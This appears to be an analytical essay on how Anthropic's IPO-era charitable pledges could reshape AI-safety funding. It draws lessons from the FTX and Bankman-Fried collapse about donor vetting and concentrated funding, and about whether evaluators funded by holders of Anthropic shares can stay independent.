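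The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. US law requires a registered charity to permanently dedicate its assets to charitable purposes, but an ordinary company has no such duty. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says it chose this structure so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, including direct payments to groups of people. The only firm restriction Anthropic announced is that the fund won't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic promised more details about governance later.

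The employees' money is more likely to reach independent charities soon. About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares through a company program, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). At $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated the match at about $53 billion and the employees' own pledges at $23 billion, or about 2.3 matching shares for each share pledged.

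The match is a cost to the company's other owners. Before the listing, Anthropic reported a large non-cash expense linked to its charitable giving (Weinberg, *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*). The matching shares carry no votes, but Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says this class of share generally converts to ordinary voting stock when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. So a charity should be able to sell them on the open market.

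The money will be delayed, though, because most shareholders have agreed to a lockup, a period after a listing when they can't sell. It could last 180 days, until mid-May 2027, or end sooner once Anthropic has reported its first-quarter results. Pollard says that many employees can't give away most of their shares before then either. Even after that, the money may sit in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction. These funds have no deadline for passing money on to working charities, so an employee could give away shares in May 2027 and not choose the charities until 2035.

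The largest pledge, from Anthropic's seven co-founders, is also the weakest. They have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. But according to the S-1, these pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, the timing or who will benefit. Their lockup lasts up to a year. No charity could sue them if they changed their minds, though it would be unfair to assume they will, especially since they made the promise in public.

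The value of all this changes daily. TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion, which excludes the founders, had fallen to $144 billion by 23 November. That $12 billion drop is about 100 times what the four main funders gave to AI safety in 2022.

### How much is for AI safety?

Nobody has publicly reserved a share of the Public Benefit Fund, the employee program or the founders' pledge for AI safety. Anthropic says its own safety research will stay inside the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefits. The company says the fund might, for example, help workers harmed by AI, but *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't said how. The company's other recent commitments include $200 million for research and other work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for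 charities in the San Francisco area.

The clearest exception is the $40 million that Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classifies this as policy spending rather than charity, and it does not pay researchers' salaries.

Anthropic's employees are probably the best hope for new AI-safety grants. They choose their own causes, and many joined because they worry about AI. But Pollard found that groups working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same money. The treasury secretary says at least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US government savings program for children.

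Employees' pledges and the match come to about $70 billion, and even a small fraction of that would change the field of AI safety. If 1% went to the field, spread evenly over ten years, it would provide $70 million a year, about what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022. At 10%, it would provide $700 million a year, six times what the four main funders gave in 2022. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the dollar amounts assume that the share price holds.

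Projections for philanthropy as a whole are even larger. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, Stan reports. In May, Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated at least $37 billion. The two estimates may not be independent, since Coefficient links to Ransohoff's essay when explaining its own expectations. Neither figure is a forecast for AI safety, and organizations that need to pay staff before spring 2027 still depend mostly on their existing donors.

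## What lessons were drawn about donors, and do they hold in 2026?

The three main lessons people in AI safety drew from the collapse were to scrutinize donors more closely, make grants more openly, and rely on more sources of money. Closer scrutiny of Bankman-Fried might have limited the damage, though it probably wouldn't have exposed the fraud. Having more donors offers less protection in 2026 than it would have in 2022, because many of them own shares in the same few AI companies. Some of these donors' grantees also judge how safe those companies are.

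### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

The first warnings came from Alameda, about a year before FTX existed. Bankman-Fried launched the trading firm in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and effective altruist donors supplied its early capital. By early 2018, staff couldn't work out how much money it had. That April, four managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out and threatened to resign if he refused. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), they accused him in a planning document of misreporting numbers and keeping bad results from investors, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused the buyout, and all four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

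Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three of the movement's leaders: Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded CEA and later advised the Future Fund; Nick Beckstead, who later ran the fund; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. One of them wrote in an email seen by TIME that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

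Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019 but kept MacAskill's support. In 2022, Elon Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, who was interested in investing in Twitter, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

Nobody who gave these warnings says they mentioned a specific crime. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, after the walkout. A former Alameda employee argues in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX began couldn't have had first-hand knowledge of how it later treated customers' money.

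### Did the professionals miss it too?

In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill says people who had left Alameda described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and inclined to double down instead of accepting a lower return. In hindsight he calls this foreshadowing. But they had also expected Alameda to fail, and it seemed to be a huge success. Sequoia and BlackRock invested in Bankman-Fried's businesses, and some of his old critics took Future Fund grants, advised the fund or kept much of their savings on FTX. MacAskill concluded at the time that either the critics had been wrong or Bankman-Fried had matured.

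One commenter replied that the critics' return was "completely meaningless" as evidence, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to its money. That goes a little too far, since people who thought FTX was about to collapse wouldn't have kept their own savings there. But the financial incentive is a good reason to give less weight to someone who took a grant.

Another commenter estimated in November 2021 that FTX customers had a 10% chance per year of losing their money, then lowered the estimate to 5% in March 2022. Sequoia's investment and an audit, among other things, had reassured the commenter, who was worried about hacks and bad investments, not fraud. The commenter lost some savings in the bankruptcy.

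So the defence works well against the charge that the movement's leaders should have detected the fraud, but much less well against the charge that they should have kept more distance. A venture capital firm can reasonably accept a 10% chance of collapse because it can lose only what it invests and might make many times that. A charity doesn't get those gains, and it can lose its reputation and money it has already spent. The leaders also had private warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty from people who had worked with him, and there is no sign that the investors had heard them. Those warnings justified some simple precautions, such as not vouching for him and keeping FTX's name off the fund. The commenter who gave the 10% estimate had recommended the second precaution at the time.

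It is still unclear what MacAskill heard. The complaints he lists are nearly all about competence and appetite for risk. TIME's sources say they also told him about lying, a broken promise over who would own the company, and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. A reader asked him to explain the difference, which matters because a charity should be much more alarmed by a donor who lies than by one who manages badly.

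### The investigations and the new checks

Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then included CEA, had a particular reason to investigate because two of its trustees, MacAskill and Beckstead, had also held roles at the FTX Foundation. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), speaking for the investigation, said the three FTX insiders who pleaded guilty had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the British charity's assets and deal with conflicts of interest.

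These findings answer the narrow question of whether the charities knew about the theft, and hardly anyone had accused them of knowing. Many people wanted to know why the earlier warnings had made so little difference, but Effective Ventures didn't publish anything from the investigation that explained this.

Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity after the collapse, explains in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* why he opposed a second, public investigation. Mintz's investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. He also argued that the people with the most useful information had legal and reputational reasons not to share it and would probably insist on anonymity, making the results less convincing. A commenter on *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* also expected an investigation to be boring, since rumours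 aren't a good way to detect fraud. Robinson may be right about the cost, but TIME learned a good deal from seven interviews and some old documents.

Effective Ventures began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and started a list of people whose money it wouldn't accept. It also gave more weight to judgments of character, and at least one of its projects decided not to approach a donor as a result. But its screening tool relies mainly on legal cases and reports of misconduct, so it can easily miss someone who hasn't been caught. Robinson admits that the new checks probably wouldn't have discovered the fraud at FTX. He thinks that would have taken at least a financial audit by experts.

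Nathan Young, who was part of the community in 2022, goes further in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026), arguing that Open Philanthropy should have set aside money to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. He wants similar scrutiny of today's funders, including Lightcone Commons, and would welcome applications to it from investigative journalists.

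Even an investigation as expensive as Mintz's would have cost less than 0.5% of the $160 million that the Future Fund said it had awarded. Private investigators couldn't have forced FTX to show its bank records, but they could have interviewed the people who walked out in 2018 and asked for their planning document. Getting someone to act on the report would have been harder. Open Philanthropy could have ignored an awkward finding about Bankman-Fried, and would have had an even stronger reason to ignore one about Moskovitz. Publishing the results would help, as would having a funder with no ties to the donor commission the work.

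### Secret regrantors, conflicts and speed

Young asked mainly about grantmaking, because he thinks the freewheeling regranting of 2022 may be back. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that the worst errors were "errors of omission not commission".

Chen didn't give a list, but other accounts support him. Several people knew something worrying, but nobody was responsible for putting the information together. Robinson says some mistakes happened because responsibility was spread across many people. Commenting on MacAskill's post, one person recalled taking concerns to CEA's community health team, which handles complaints, and finding it short of resources. Another doubted that a team used to handling personal disputes could judge how someone ran a business.

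In 2022, some Effective Ventures projects also made the mistake of spending money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were drawing on the charities' general funds. Effective Ventures later required projects to keep reserves.

The Future Fund also kept its regrantors' names private to avoid distorting relationships in the community. In his reply to Young, Chen respects that reason but doubts that the secrecy worked. Young has heard that groups of friends performed for regrantors anyway, and that at least one regrantor chose people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and name nobody, so they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour was. They do suggest that the secrecy failed unfairly, because a regrantor's friends could find out who had money, while strangers couldn't apply to that person or notice a conflict of interest. Manifund names its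 regrantors, which exposes them to more lobbying but lets outsiders check their choices.

Conflicts of interest were harder to catch because fund staff usually approved grants within 72 hours and so presumably relied heavily on what regrantors told them. Young suggests using prediction markets to let people bet on whether each Lightcone Commons evaluator will fail to declare an important conflict. Donors could treat a high price as a warning before following that evaluator's advice. Someone would still have to decide which conflicts were important, and the people best placed to bet might be the evaluator's friends.

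Chen would like an "AI safety court" that hears complaints and publishes its reasoning, with much less effort and expense than a real court. Young wants a way to report problems that affect the whole field, though he worries about discouraging people from speaking or acting freely. Either body would have given people somewhere to take a warning, which they lacked in 2018, though neither would have had legal power over Bankman-Fried.

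Grantmakers will face more pressure to move quickly as more money arrives. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI-safety grants and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That is roughly $17 million to $33 million each. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* says that effective altruists were only starting to discuss what sudden wealth was doing to their movement when FTX collapsed.

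### Three kinds of concentration

A field can depend too heavily on its donors in at least three ways. It may have so few that one person's bankruptcy, arrest or change of mind takes away much of its funding. Its donors may hold the same asset, so they all lose money when its value falls. Or they may have a financial stake in something their grantees are supposed to judge, which can be a problem even if they keep giving.

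Adding donors solves only the first of these. Suppose a field has one donor with $10 billion, 70% of it in AI shares. If those shares fall by 80% and everything else holds its value, the donor loses 56% of the total (70% of 80%) and has $4.4 billion left. Now suppose that five donors have $2 billion each, also with 70% in AI shares. Each loses 56%, and together they again have $4.4 billion. If donors cut their grants in proportion to their wealth, the field's losses look like this:

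| Invented field | If one donor leaves | If AI shares fall 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One donor, with 70% in AI shares | 100% | 56% |
| Five equal donors, each with 70% in AI shares | 20% | 56% |
| Five equal donors, only one of whom has AI shares (70%) | 20% | 11% |

The 80% fall comes from Chen, who asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose that much of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, and said their own guess would have been higher. These are guesses, but a 10% chance of losing more than half the field's money would be worth planning for.

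The example may be too optimistic, because a crash in AI shares could hurt the rest of the economy. Anthropic employees have told one of Chen's respondents that they expect this. If the donors' other investments fell by a third, the loss would rise from 56% to 66%. Something similar happened in 2022, when crypto and Meta shares both fell sharply and hurt the two largest AI-safety donors, even though they held different assets.

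Another of Chen's respondents thinks a crash might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is a good argument if the shares fall because the technology disappoints, though researchers would still need salaries. It fails if the shares fall because of price competition or, in Chen's example, because the US government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Dangerous AI would then be as close as before, and the field would have less than half its money.

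The number of people who decide where the money goes also matters. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that the newly rich will rely on a few advisers, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. If hundreds of Anthropic employees follow the same advice, a project that one adviser dislikes may be no better off than it was with a single donor.

### How Anthropic's money differs from FTX's

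FTX gave away money taken from its customers, while Anthropic's employees earned their shares. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio argues that nobody would claw back the employees' donations even if the whole industry collapsed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). A charity that sells donated shares promptly and keeps the cash should be fairly safe, but one that hires staff based on a pledge takes much the same risk as the Future Fund's grantees did.

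Some critics see a closer resemblance. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, argues that Bankman-Fried showed how the movement encourages rich people to think they know better than everyone else where their money should go. This is a complaint about arrogance, which vetting would do little to address. It does not suggest that Anthropic's money is stolen.

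The more serious new problem is independence, because many AI-safety researchers now study, test or criticize Anthropic, the company whose shares may pay for their work. FTX also owned Anthropic shares, but few AI-safety researchers had reason to judge its main business, a cryptocurrency exchange.

### Are AI-safety groups independent of Anthropic?

Bass makes the harshest version of the accusation, saying that METR is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews companies' safety claims, and Bass says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed it as an outside evaluator. But he says METR depends on funders whose wealth comes largely from Good Ventures' Anthropic shares, so if Anthropic failed, both those funders and METR would be in trouble.

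More broadly, Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI is starting to rise and fall with AI companies' valuations. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the companies. People also move between the movement and the companies. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, now works at Anthropic. Senior researcher Joe Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design Claude's character, a move he describes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

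METR's policy is stricter than Bass's description suggests. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said that it had generally been even stricter in practice, and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The stated policy rules out being on an AI company's payroll but not taking grants from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares, so the indirect link Bass describes could still exist. How much that link matters depends on how much of METR's budget comes from such funders.

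Suppose a foundation has 70% of its wealth in Anthropic and pays half of an evaluator's budget. If the evaluator publishes a damning report and Anthropic's shares fall by 10%, the foundation loses 7% of its wealth. If it then cuts all its grants by 7%, the evaluator loses 3.5% of its budget, which is hardly a reason to hide a catastrophic risk. But if the foundation is angry enough to stop funding the evaluator, the evaluator loses half its budget. So the danger comes much more from what the evaluator thinks its funder will tolerate than from the share price.

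METR's recent work doesn't look timid. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covered METR's doubts about the method. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, which a determined critic could cite as a sign of timidity. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, which gives little credit to Anthropic's safety work.

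The Center for AI Safety has criticized Anthropic more bluntly. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the center led a public statement about the company's risk-taking the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories. Transformer reports that the center has no published policy on donations from AI company employees. This suggests that a group's donation rules are a poor guide to how willing it is to criticize AI companies.

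These examples count against Bass's claim that such groups can't risk hurting Anthropic. They are weaker evidence about which groups get funded. Donors naturally support people they agree with, so a field can drift toward a company's views without anyone changing their mind or hiding a result. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to get much Anthropic money. The head of PauseAI's American branch has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. There are other reasons to reject a grant application, but a donor with a large stake in Anthropic will find it hard to prove that the stake wasn't one of them.

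The best reply to the critics is that few other people will fund AI safety. In *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes*, MacAskill says he has approached many wealthy people over the years, almost always without success. People who made their money in AI are more likely to take its risks seriously, and refusing their donations could leave some safety work undone. Coefficient has admitted that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

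This is a strong argument for accepting the money, but it doesn't require donors to keep it in AI shares. A foundation that sold its Anthropic stake and bought a broad mix of investments would be less exposed to a crash and have less reason to protect the company. But it would give up any further gains, which could be enormous, as the FTX estate's early sale showed. A donor who funds ordinary research might reasonably risk keeping the shares. It seems better to fund organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models with money whose value doesn't depend on their findings, even if there is less of it.
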